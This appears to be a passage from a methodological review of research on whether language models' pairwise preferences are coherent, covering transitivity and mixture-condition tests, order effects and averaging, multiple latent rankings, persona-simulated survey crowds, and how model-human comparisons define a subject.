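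Mazeika and colleagues fitted separate scales to different versions of the questions instead of averaging over wordings. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, they used questions in seven languages, questions with typing errors or altered punctuation, and questions with labels such as "Red" and "Blue" in place of "A" and "B". They also put unrelated programming material before the questions. The scales correlated strongly, which is good evidence that the models' average utilities do not depend much on such details. However, each scale was fitted to answers that combined both orders of the options.

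### Seven moral principles, before and after averaging

Wasson and colleagues asked five models which of two situations was morally worse. Each situation is a one-sentence description of somebody violating one of seven principles: physical care, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority, loyalty and sanctity. In one, a man lashes his pony with a whip for breaking loose, which violates physical care. In another, a coach celebrates with the opposing team's players after they win, which violates loyalty.

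The descriptions came from an earlier study in which people rated how wrong each violation was. Wasson and colleagues sorted them into six blocks by severity, with one violation of each principle in every block. The seven principles make 21 pairs per block. Presenting each pair in both orders gave 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities for each model and 60 sets in total. They read each probability from the first token of the reply.

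They tested each set against the mixture condition, weak stochastic transitivity, and a stricter version of weak stochastic transitivity that requires the model to follow one ranking with a probability of at least 0.9 on every pair. They then averaged each model's 12 sets and ran the tests again.

| Model | Weak stochastic transitivity | 90% threshold | Mixture condition | After averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
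| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 | passes the first and third |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | passes the first and third |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 3 of 12 | passes the first and third |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | passes the first and third |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 | fails all three |
| Total | 36 of 60 | 8 of 60 | 13 of 60 | |

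Before averaging, no model passed any of the tests on all 12 of its sets. None of Gemini's individual sets satisfied the mixture condition, but their average did. In the averaged rankings, all four models that passed put physical care first and loyalty last, as most people did in an earlier experiment with the same principles.

Of the 24 sets that failed weak stochastic transitivity, 15 were close to passing, with only one circular triple among the 35 in each set. A model that answered at random would almost never pass, because only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible patterns of majority choices over seven options (0.24%) fit a ranking.

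The mixture condition is harder to satisfy when a model's choice probabilities are close to 0 or 1. In the fourth severity block, GPT-5.2 followed the same ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair, in both orders, yet one of the two sets failed the condition. Probabilities such as 0.99, 0.99 and 0.95 are enough to cause this, since 0.99 + 0.99 − 0.95 = 1.03, which is above the limit of 1. Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly and made no allowance for chance, so even a tiny violation counts as a failure. A human participant with the same probabilities, answering each question 20 times, would normally pass, because Regenwetter and colleagues counted only violations too large to be likely by chance. The 13 passes out of 60 are therefore not comparable with pass rates from experiments on people.

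Wasson and colleagues write that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok do not match any of these models' rankings in individual sets. Their detailed results support this for DeepSeek and Grok, and also for Gemini. But GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking in the fourth severity block, in both orders. DeepSeek's and Grok's averaged rankings each differ from one of that model's individual rankings only by a swap of two neighbouring principles. An average of similar rankings will often not match any of them exactly, so the lack of an exact match is weaker evidence of distortion than the change from failing to passing.

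### Why the averages pass

Suppose a model mostly picks whichever option comes first, but also slightly prefers x to y, y to z and x to z. It picks the first option 95% of the time when it prefers that option and 85% of the time when it doesn't. The researcher asks "x or y?", "y or z?" and "z or x?", then asks all three with the options swapped.

| | P(xy) | P(yz) | P(xz) | P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) | Both tests |
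|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 1.75 | fails |
| Swapped order | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.95 | −0.65 | fails |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | passes |

In each order, the model's majority choices form a cycle. Averaging over the orders cancels the preference for the first option and leaves a slight lean that fits the ranking xyz.

Averaging also moves the probabilities towards 0.5, the middle of the region that the mixture condition allows. With three options, any probabilities between one third and two thirds satisfy the condition, because the sum is at most 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. A model can therefore pass after averaging because its answers in different sets disagreed so much that the averages show little preference.

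The region that satisfies the mixture condition is convex, so averaging can turn a failure of the condition into a pass but never a pass into a failure. Averaging can, however, create violations of weak stochastic transitivity. Llama 4 had at most five circular triples in any single set but 11 after averaging.

The order of the options had a large effect on these models. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity block, swapping the situations changed the model's ranking or its circular triples. Gemini's answers in the fifth block are an extreme case. The two orders gave these rankings, from most to least wrong:

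- **original order:** physical care, sanctity, emotional care, liberty, fairness, authority, loyalty
- **swapped order:** loyalty, authority, fairness, emotional care, liberty, sanctity, physical care

For 20 of the 21 pairs, all except emotional care and liberty, Gemini's majority choice changed with the order of the situations and did not depend on what happened in them. Both sets of choices still passed weak stochastic transitivity, because a model that always picks the first option can pass when the pairs happen to be listed in a suitable order. Testing before averaging is therefore not a reliable check either.

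Wasson and colleagues also averaged over the severity blocks, which contain different situations. A model that rates whipping a pony as worse than disloyalty, but a squirrel's death as less serious than disloyalty, may be consistent across all the situations. Averaging its answers gives a probability for "physical care against loyalty", although nobody asked the model to compare the two in general. The adviser's student made a similar mistake when he combined her choices from different days.

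The averages seem to contain information about the models' judgments. GPT-5.2 and Gemini had the same averaged ranking, out of 5,040 possible rankings. Ordering the seven principles by people's average ratings of the six violations of each gives the same ranking, except that liberty and emotional care are swapped. But the averaged ranking may reflect how bad the particular situations were rather than how much the models care about each principle. People rated the violation of physical care as worse than the violation of loyalty in every block.

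The published results don't show which kind of averaging turned the failures into passes, because the two were done together. Averaging only the two orders is guaranteed, by convexity, to satisfy the mixture condition in the four combinations of model and block where both orders already did. Checking the other 26 would require repeating the tests with the 60 sets of probabilities, which Wasson and colleagues have published.

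### Statements that vary in intensity

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) used a different test. They reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. Many models failed this test even when the results were averaged over order.

They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' collection and had Claude Opus 4.6 turn each into a ladder of seven versions, from least to most desirable, with the original statement in the middle. The instructions gave the example of a generator that ranges from poor to excellent quality. After human checks and an audit by GPT-5.5, they kept 100 ladders.

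The researchers then compared each rung with the same 30 unrelated statements. They ran 20 trials for every pair, ten in each order, and combined them into a win rate. Each ladder and comparison statement therefore had a curve of seven win rates, one for each rung, and each model had 3,000 curves. A curve passed if the win rate never fell from one rung to the next.

With step-by-step reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-Mini passed on 74.3% of its curves and the larger GPT-5.4 on 58.6%. But when asked to compare two rungs of the same ladder directly, both models picked the better one more than 99% of the time.

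The ladder test is a form of the mixture condition. Let x be a higher rung, y the rung below it, and z the comparison statement. If the model always prefers the higher rung, P(xy) is 1, and the condition becomes

1 + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1, or P(xz) ≥ P(yz)

The model must therefore choose the higher rung over the comparison statement at least as often as it chooses the lower rung. A fall in this rate from 0.9 at the lower rung to 0.7 at the higher one breaks the rule, but it would not affect the accuracy measure of Mazeika and colleagues, because the model still chooses the ladder statement more often than not. This is one way a model can look coherent in one study and incoherent in the other.

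The test is strict because a curve fails if it dips at any of the six steps between the ladder's seven rungs. If dips were independent and equally likely at every step, a score of 74.3% would correspond to a dip at about one step in 20, and a score of 58.6% to about one in 12. Ajayi and colleagues acknowledge that some dips may occur because a model can hardly tell neighbouring rungs apart.

The test can also be too lenient. A curve that stays at 0 or 1 on every rung passes because it never falls, but it doesn't show that the model distinguishes between the rungs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate of all the models, 80.1% with reasoning on, but its average win rates hardly changed from the bottom of the ladders to the top, and it had the smallest share of curves with a statistically significant trend, 58.0%. A flat curve is still reasonable if every version of a statement is better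 than the comparison.

Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that coherence rises with scale. Among the GPT-5.4 models, Mini did better than both the smaller Nano and the full model, with or without reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, passed on 60.0% of its curves without reasoning, slightly more than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning. However, three models from one family cannot establish how coherence changes with size, and Mazeika and colleagues compared a wider range of models on a different measure. The two results are compatible if larger models are better at keeping their majority choices in order but no better at making small adjustments to their choice probabilities.

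They also report large differences between topics and suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training data. With reasoning on, models passed the test on an average of 89% of curves about life and species but only 39% of those about personal freedom. However, there were only four ladders on life and species and three on personal freedom, so the differences could come from a few unusual statements.

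### Whether to average out order effects

Mazeika and colleagues defend averaging over order by arguing that order effects are how a model expresses indifference when it has to choose. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when they lowered it to $1,000, it chose the car in both orders. On this view, always answering "A" means that the model values $3,000 and the car about equally, so the pooled probability of 0.5 describes its preference correctly.

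The order of the options can also make a model's preferences look intransitive. Suppose GPT-4o in the example also answers "A" in both orders when the options are $4,000 and the car, but always prefers $4,000 to $3,000. If a researcher asks "$3,000 or the car?", "the car or $4,000?" and "$4,000 or $3,000?", it will choose $3,000, the car and $4,000, and these preferences form a circle. If the researcher averages over both orders, the car ties with each sum and $4,000 beats $3,000, so the model passes both tests. Calling it incoherent because of the circle would be harsh, since a person who values the car at somewhere between $3,000 and $4,000 might be equally unsure.

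As broader evidence, the researchers report that averaging over both orders made the utility scale fit much better for many models. This shows that the averages contain a preference, but it does not show that the order effect means indifference. If a model had a habit of picking "A", averaging would cancel the habit in the same way and the fit would also improve.

In the fifth severity block of Wasson's results, Gemini judged whipping the pony worse than celebrating with the other team in one order, and the reverse in the other. A tendency to favour one position is a more natural explanation than indifference, at least for this model when it answers immediately. Indifference would mean that Gemini regards the two acts as about equally wrong, but its averaged ranking puts physical care at the top and loyalty at the bottom.

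If order effects come from indifference, they should be common between outcomes with similar utilities and rare between outcomes with very different utilities. The three prices in the GPT-4o example fit this pattern. Mazeika and colleagues could test whether it holds across all their pairs by comparing the size of each pair's order effect with the difference between its fitted utilities.

Whether to average also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Averaging over order is a sensible way to find out which option a model leans towards, as it is with people. But someone who asks a model for one decision presents the options in only one order. If the model's answer reverses when the options change places, it is unreliable for that purpose even if its average is perfectly transitive, so the results for each order matter separately.

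Order effects also can't explain the failures Ajayi and colleagues found. They averaged over both orders, so a model that answered "A" whenever it was indifferent would lose on the lowest rungs, tie on the middle ones and win on the highest, and its curve would pass.

### Answers without reasoning

Wasson and colleagues tested their models with step-by-step reasoning switched off. They note that models can reach different conclusions when they elaborate before answering, and they leave open whether reasoning would make the models' choices more transitive. Mazeika and colleagues also told their models to answer with a single letter. Much of the evidence in this dispute therefore comes from immediate answers, although people often use current models with reasoning switched on.

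Ajayi and colleagues tested six models with and without averaging. The table shows the share of curves that passed and the share with a statistically significant trend from the bottom of the ladder to the top.

| Model | Passed, no reasoning | Passed, reasoning | Trend, no reasoning | Trend, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
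| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Reasoning raised the pass rate for five of the six models, by a lot for the GPT-5.4 family and by a few points for Nemotron and Claude. GLM's pass rate fell by almost nine points. The share of curves with a trend fell for every model, which could mean that some of the extra passes came from flat curves, where the model chose the same option whatever the rung. Reasoning probably makes many models' choices more consistent, but these figures may overstate the improvement.

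The results do not show what reasoning would do to Wasson's moral choices, which involve different questions and a different test. A researcher could find out by sampling 20 answers to each of the 21 pairs, in six blocks and two orders, for a total of 5,040 answers per model. With 20 answers, a choice probability near one half has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so the researcher would also need a statistical test of the kind used with people. Small violations like the 1.03 above would then no longer count as failures.

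## Does a language model behave like a crowd?

Condorcet's voters each have a consistent ranking, but as a group they choose in a circle. A language model might do the same if it contained several consistent rankings and each answer followed only one of them. Chawla, Thompson and Young propose this explanation in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026). Other researchers try to simulate a crowd by telling a model to answer as hundreds of different people.

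### Several rankings in one model

Language models learn from text by millions of authors who disagree with one another, and companies then train them on feedback from many people who also disagree. Chawla and colleagues suspect that both stages leave a population of viewpoints in the model, which they call a "parliament of thoughts". They mean only that the model's choices look as if they came from several rankings, and make no claim about how the network produces them.

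Seven models compared pairs of items in four tasks, each with 50 items and therefore 1,225 pairs. Two tasks have factual answers: which of two American cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life (the time in which half of a radioactive substance decays). The other two call for judgment: which of two jokes is funnier, and which of two pedestrians a runaway car should hit. The pedestrians come from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars, and differ in features such as age, occupation and whether they are crossing legally. Each model saw every pair in four wordings and both orders, and was sampled repeatedly on each version.

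The analysis starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into scores. Each item has a score θ, and the chance of choosing x over y rises with the difference between their scores. Chawla and colleagues allow several complete sets of scores, called components, and assume that each comparison draws one component at random. In component k, the model tosses a fair coin with probability αk and otherwise follows the scores:

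Pk(xy) = αk/2 + (1 − αk) × σ(θxk − θyk), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The overall choice probability is the average over the components, weighted by how often each one comes up:

P(xy) = π1 P1(xy) + π2 P2(xy) + …

Condorcet's circle appears in this model if three equally likely components rank the options xyz, yzx and zxy, each component's first, second and third options score 2, 0 and −2, and there are no coin tosses. The components xyz and zxy choose x over y 88% of the time and yzx does so 2% of the time, so the model as a whole chooses x over y 59% of the time. By symmetry, it also chooses y over z and z over x 59% of the time.

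The fitting procedure allows at most five components and favours solutions with few. Chawla and colleagues summarise each solution by its effective number of components, exp(−Σ πk ln πk), which is 1 if one component has all the weight and 5 if five share it equally. For comparison, they fitted the same model to people's answers in the Moral Machine. This gave components with weights of 59%, 26% and 15%, so the effective number is about 2.6.

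| | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |
| People | 2.57 | | | |

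*The fitting procedure did not converge properly.

The largest human component favors sparing children and pregnant women, while the next largest favors sparing law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single component resembles the largest human one (rank correlation 0.68). Gemma 3 12B, an older and smaller model from the same family, has components that match neither human component. One favors sparing a pregnant woman but sacrificing a child in a pushchair. A model can therefore have roughly as many components as a human crowd without having the same preferences.

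Adding components never worsens the fit to existing data, so Chawla and colleagues also tested predictions. They hid all the comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest, predicted the hidden choice shares, and repeated this until they had hidden every pair once. Allowing several components improved the predictions most on the Moral Machine and the half-lives, and little or not at all on jokes and city populations.

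They explain the difference by saying that the models have nearly a single ranking on jokes and populations. Their own counts contradict this, since five of the seven models have several components on jokes and four do on populations. In those cases the extra components fitted the observed pairs but didn't help much to predict new ones, so they are weak evidence that the models have extra rankings.

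### Other explanations for the components

Chawla and colleagues argue that no single ranking, however noisy, could have produced the choices. They tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which is stricter than the weak version. If a model chooses x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time, the strong rule requires it to choose x over z at least 80% of the time. They simulated choices from a single scale, using a flexible curve to relate the gap between two items to the choice probability, and compared the violations in the simulated and real choices. The real violations were significantly larger for nearly every model and task. The excess remained when they analysed each combination of wording and order separately, so pooling the prompts did not cause it.

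However, the simulated scale adds the same amount of noise to every item. The scale that Mazeika and colleagues fitted to their 500 outcomes gives each item its own noise, which can break the strong rule even though there is still only one scale. For example, three jokes x, y and z might have average utilities of 1.5, 0.5 and 0 and noise of 0.6, 0.8 and 3, so that the model rates z very highly in some samples and very poorly in others. The model will then choose x over y 84% of the time and y over z 56% of the time, but x over z only 69% of the time, below the 84% that the strong rule requires.

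Noise of this kind cannot explain everything. On the Moral Machine, GPT-OSS 20B preferred to sacrifice the male athlete rather than the male executive, the executive rather than the old woman, and, by a wide margin, the old woman rather than the athlete. A scale with bell-shaped noise never produces a circle of majority choices. Lopsided noise could produce mild circles, as in Butler and Pogrebna's lotteries, where each option usually beats the next. But Chawla and colleagues' main measure adds up all violations of the strong rule, so it does not separate circles from shortfalls like the one in the joke example. A fairer test would compare the mixture with a single scale that has its own noise for each item, using the same hidden pairs.

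Inconsistency also appears where the fit has only one ranking. OLMo 3 7B has a single component on half-lives, yet its excess violations there are the fifth largest of the 27 combinations of model and task that Chawla and colleagues list for separate wordings and orders. They are about three times as large as those of GPT-OSS 20B on the Moral Machine, where that model has almost four components. If inconsistency came mainly from having several rankings, models with one ranking should show little of it.

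The factual tasks raise a different problem, because their answers don't depend on values. Denver is the 19th largest American city. In DeepSeek-R1 14B's fit, two components with weights of 29% and 12% rank it third, almost level with New York, and the component with the most weight ranks it 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and distinguish it from the plural values they see in the moral choices. A human crowd also contains people with different false beliefs about Denver, so this result is compatible with a crowd. But a high number of components doesn't by itself show that a model holds several systems of values, since it could also come from confusion.

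DeepSeek-R1 14B's 4.89 on the Moral Machine is also close to the procedure's maximum of five. When Chawla and colleagues tested the procedure on data simulated from five components, it found those with large weights but estimated the small ones less accurately. It failed when there were many very similar components or when most choices were random. The 4.89 is therefore better evidence that one scale with equal noise is too simple than that the model has five rankings.

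Each comparison also came from a separate conversation, so the data show that some samples overrate Denver and some overrate another city, but not whether the same samples do both. That connection comes from the fitted model. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they have no independent check on the components, and that correlated noise could produce the same pattern, for instance if the language model's opinions of all doctors rise and fall together. They suggest looking for the components in the models' written reasoning or network activity. If samples whose reasoning appeals to vulnerability consistently matched one component and samples that appeal to law-abidingness matched another, the components would look much more like members of a crowd.

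### Why another experiment finds no blend of rankings

The mixture model of Chawla and colleagues implies the mixture condition. Choosing by Bradley–Terry scores is equivalent to adding independent random noise to each item's score and choosing the item with the higher total, and each draw of the noise ranks all the items. A coin toss is equivalent to picking one of all possible rankings at random, each equally likely. Every component is therefore a blend of rankings, and so is any average of them. But 47 of the 60 sets of moral choices that Wasson and colleagues collected failed the condition.

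The two articles use "random utility" differently, which makes them look more opposed than they are. Chawla and colleagues mean one scale with equal, independent noise, while Wasson and colleagues' general random utility model means any blend of rankings. Chawla and colleagues reject only the narrow version, and their replacement is a case of the general one.

Some of the 47 failures may be too small to matter, because the test made no allowance for chance. A model fitted to repeated samples would instead treat tiny violations as noise. Wasson and colleagues also leave a blank where they should state the test's numerical tolerance.

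Averaging may explain more, because the mixture model was fitted to choices pooled over four wordings and both orders. Pooling can make choices that fail the mixture condition pass it, as it did for four of the five models in Wasson and colleagues' experiment. Chawla and colleagues analysed each wording and order separately, but there they tested the strong rule, which a mixture of rankings can violate. A researcher could use their data to test the mixture condition directly, by checking whether P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) exceeds 1 by more than sampling error for each of the 19,600 groups of three among the fifty items, separately for each wording and order. Frequent violations would show that the model does not draw from a fixed set of rankings, even if the pooled choices satisfy the condition.

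The experiments also share no models, and Wasson and colleagues switched reasoning off, while some of the other seven models reasoned before choosing. Reasoning could make a model behave more like a crowd. In one sample the reasoning might start with who is most vulnerable, and in another with who broke the law, and the choice would follow from that starting point. A model that answers at once has no intermediate step that could commit it to a viewpoint. This is a guess, but it is easy to test by running one model with and without reasoning on the same pairs.

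A language model might also behave like a crowd in which the question affects which member answers. Suppose the student asks his adviser "A or B?" only on Mondays, when her ranking is ABC, "B or C?" only on Wednesdays (BCA) and "C or A?" only on Fridays (CAB). She will always choose A on Mondays, B on Wednesdays and C on Fridays. Her choice probabilities form a cycle and break the mixture condition, although she has a consistent ranking every day. A language model computes its answer from the whole prompt, so the description of a whipped pony might bring out one viewpoint and the description of a disloyal coach another.

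This would reconcile the two results, but it would also make the idea of a crowd impossible to test with choice probabilities. If the mix of rankings can change with each pair of options, a crowd could produce any set of choices. The claim that a model contains a crowd is informative only if the crowd's members stay the same across questions.

Whether a language model should behave like a crowd depends on its use. Wasson and colleagues cite an argument that models with many users should accommodate several sets of moral commitments. They add that consistently applying a single ranking may be better where a protocol governs high-stakes decisions.

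### What turns many answers into a crowd

In 1907 the English scientist Francis Galton analysed 787 guesses of the weight of an ox. The middle half of the guesses spanned 74 pounds, but the median was off by only 9 pounds, or less than 1%. Such a result is possible because the guesses differ from one another and their errors are largely independent.

A crowd's guesses need to be independent as well as varied, because averaging does not remove an error that everybody shares. With as much spread as Galton's crowd had, the median of 787 unrelated and unbiased guesses would typically miss by only two or three pounds. The crowd's median missed by more than that, so the guessers probably shared part of their error.

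Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, tried to simulate a crowd by varying participants' names. They combined titles such as Mr and Ms with 500 surnames, 100 from each of five racial groups in American census data, and had OpenAI's models complete records of experiments with the named people as participants.

One of the experiments was the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The largest model tested in this game, text-davinci-002, almost always accepted fair offers and rarely accepted offers of $0 or $1, as people do. The players' names also had a consistent effect across offers. If Ms Huang was more likely than average to accept $2 from Mr Wagner, she was also more likely to accept $3 from him. Across pairs of names, acceptance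 rates for different offers between $1 and $4 had correlations above 0.9.

These linked answers show that a name can make a model's separate samples cohere as one person's answers do. However, the differences were partly too clear-cut. Simulated men accepted a $2 offer from a woman about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted one from a man about 20% of the time, and the two distributions hardly overlapped. Aher and colleagues note that experiments with people often find gender differences in this game, but not consistent ones.

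The simulated crowd did not behave like a human one on general-knowledge questions. Aher and colleagues asked ten questions, including five from a 2013 study in which 52 people had estimated quantities such as the number of bones in an adult's body. With text-davinci-003, ChatGPT and GPT-4, at least half of the simulated participants gave exactly the right answer, and the middle half of the answers did not vary. Most gave the melting point of aluminium as 660 °C, for example. Earlier models did not show this pattern, so Aher and colleagues suspect that it came from training the newer ones to be truthful.

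The simulated participants' average was accurate, but they could not show the wisdom of crowds because nearly every one of them was accurate too, leaving almost no errors for averaging to remove. Lin describes this as a failure of independence, but it is at least as much a lack of spread in their answers.

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, found the same lack of spread on questions without a right answer. They ran 14 psychology studies on text-davinci-003, with about 1,000 separate runs per study at a temperature of 1. They could not carry out the planned analysis for six of the studies because nearly every run gave the same answer. Those six included studies that asked whether to sacrifice one life to save five, and whether to take $50 or a kiss from a favourite film star. In one follow-up, changing the demographic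 details in the prompt did not remove the effect.

When the runs did change their answers, they could change together. Asked for its political position, the model chose a conservative one in 99.6% of runs. With the options in reverse order, it chose a liberal one in 99.3%. Reordering the options would not make nearly all of a thousand voters change sides. The runs behaved like copies of one respondent with a strong habit. Park and colleagues found that both the "conservatives" and the "liberals" gave right-leaning answers to questions about moral values, so a run's stated position was not much use for predicting its other answers.

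### Personas in 2026

The models in those experiments are several generations old, and most researchers now write personas with more detail than a name. Argyle and colleagues started much of this work in 2023 by suggesting that a model given people's demographic details can represent different subpopulations. Aher and colleagues point out that political surveys may be easier than most cases, because opinions are strongly associated with characteristics such as race and party in the internet text used to train models. Later studies, including one by Bisbee and colleagues in 2024, found that simulated samples vary too little and understate the differences within groups.

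Longer personas do not reliably make a model's survey answers more accurate. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and Fagni, 2026) compared two models' answers with those of American respondents to the World Values Survey, in more than 70,000 combinations of respondent and question. Giving the models several personal characteristics did not clearly improve accuracy overall and often reduced it. Accuracy hardly changed on most questions, but it fell sharply on a few questions and for some under-represented groups.

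Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested how widely answers spread and how they are linked. They used three American surveys, two of which asked most respondents the same questions twice. In the survey they relied on most, 622 people answered 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and most answered again ten days later. The researchers wrote a persona for each respondent from age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. The table compares the models' answers with people's answers on this survey, and a value of 1 means the model matched people.

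| | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between answers on different subjects | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance that party explains | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |

Real people's opinions on different issues are only loosely related. Someone's view of climate policy only weakly predicts their view of taxes, and political scientists have long found that consistent ideology is concentrated among people who follow politics closely. But the simulated respondents follow the party line on nearly everything. Opinions vary too little within each party in all three models, and the correlations between a respondent's answers are too strong.

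Newer and more capable models are not obviously better. GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model that Bang and colleagues queried in October 2026, had the most exaggerated result on every measure. Some of its excess consistency may come from the procedure, however. It answered all the questions for a persona in one reply, so it could match each answer to earlier ones, whereas the researchers read the other two models' probabilities separately for each question.

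A simple simulation without a language model shows that data can match the averages of a group without reproducing the coherence of individual people. Bang and colleagues drew every answer at random from the real distribution for the respondent's party, so the shares and spread within each party were right by construction. But the correlations between topics were only about half as strong as in people, and simulated respondents who answered twice were far less consistent than real ones.

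Researchers often try to make personas more varied by raising the temperature, adding a life story, or telling the model that real people hold mixed views. Bang and colleagues found that these methods weaken the excessive correlations, but mainly by making the answers more random. They measured randomness by how often a respondent's two answers to the same question fell on opposite sides of the middle of the scale. People changed sides in 8.1% of cases over ten days, while Qwen's personas did so in 15% to 18% of cases with no time between answers.

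The researchers then sharpened the answers, which works like lowering the temperature, until Qwen's personas were about as stable as people. The correlations between answers on different subjects rose to between 1.6 and 1.9 times the human level. So with ordinary personas, Qwen could be as stable as people or have opinions as loosely connected as theirs, but not both.

Models differ in how much each persona's answers vary. Gemma's personas mostly changed sides less often than people did, and Suchecki and Florès also found little variation between repeated runs of one persona. The main problem with such models is that their simulated people differ too little from one another. Qwen has the further problem that its answers vary within each simulated person instead of between them.

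To remedy this, Bang and colleagues write the differences into the persona. Each simulated respondent gets a level of interest in politics, a random set of priorities among six basic values, and departures from the party line on particular subjects, such as being noticeably more liberal on taxes than most people with similar politics. Respondents with little interest in politics depart from the party line more often. The researchers then sharpen the answers and adjust them so that the totals for each party match a real survey.

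With these personas, Qwen's correlations between subjects were 1.10 times the human level, while its answers were about as stable as people's. Bang and colleagues also compared methods at equal stability, and theirs came closest to the human pattern of correlations for both models on all three surveys. Adding hobbies and daily routines to the personas instead did not work nearly as well, so the improvement does not come just from longer prompts.

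The remaining error was clearly larger than the difference between two samples of real people. On the survey in the table, it was 1.68 for Qwen, compared with 1.10 between two halves of the human sample. The method also needs a real survey to supply the party totals, and it was not clearly better for GPT-6.1 Sol. All three surveys concern American politics, where party matters a lot, so the results may not carry over to choices between gambles or jokes.

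The personas are far from independent of one another, as a test of reactions to news shows. In an experiment on public spending, some people read a short news-style passage about crime, terrorism, health care or the economy before answering. On average, a passage moved people's answers on its subject by 0.10 standard deviations, compared with 0.64 for Qwen's ordinary personas and 0.39 to 0.48 for the improved ones. Every persona runs on the same network, so a passage that moves one tends to move the others in the same direction, whereas a real public includes people who ignore the passage or react against it.

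Bang and colleagues cite three other recent studies with similar results. Williams and colleagues (2026) found that neither personas nor further training on survey data reproduced the correlations in the World Values Survey. Shi and Haupt (2026) simulated philosophers whose answers were too closely connected across questions. Meister and colleagues (2025) found that models describe the distribution of a group's opinions better than they simulate it. For example, a model may estimate roughly how many Republicans support a policy but fail to produce a believable set of Republicans when it answers as them one at a time.

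These studies measured correlations and spread, not transitivity, but their results suggest how personas would do on a test for circular preferences. Majority cycles can't arise when opinions fall on a single line from left to right. A public whose opinions all follow from party comes close to that, so its majority choices should fit a ranking at least as well as those of real voters. But if each persona changes its answers as often as Qwen's did, many will contradict themselves when tested individually. The simulated crowd could then look more coherent than real people when the answers are pooled, but less coherent when measured by the number of consistent individuals.

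## What published comparisons of models and people counted as one subject

Researchers who compare people with a language model have to decide what counts as one subject, and papers often cover that choice in a single sentence of the methods section. Four published comparisons each made this choice differently. In each case, a different unit would change how strong the result is, and sometimes whether people or the model did better.

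### A hundred runs as a hundred shoppers

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, asked GPT-3.5-Turbo to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices. The task had four versions, in which the goods were two risky assets, money today and money in a month, money for oneself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. One run of 25 choices counted as one "GPT subject", and each version had 100 of them. The human subjects were 347 people from a representative American sample, who did the same tasks and were randomly assigned to one of three ways of presenting the choices.

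The researchers scored each subject with the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how far a shopper's budgets would have to shrink before the purchases no longer contradicted each other. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1. The shopper who bought 2 units of rice and 4 of beans one week, and the reverse the next, scores 0.8, because in each week he could have bought the other week's bundle for 80 of his 100. The test is hard to pass by luck, since 99.9% of simulated random shoppers contradicted themselves over 25 budgets.

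| Average score | Risk | Time | Sharing | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, standard wording | 0.980 | 0.985 | 0.967 | 0.963 |
| GPT, standard wording | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| GPT, prices stated the other way round | 0.901 | 0.884 | 0.698 | 0.894 |
| GPT, choice among 11 fixed bundles | 0.843 | 0.908 | 0.871 | 0.780 |

With the standard wording, between 81 and 95 of the 100 GPT subjects made no contradictory choices, and GPT scored significantly higher than people in every version. The researchers scored each subject before averaging, so the result does not come from contradictions cancelling out across subjects, as happens with Becker's random shoppers.

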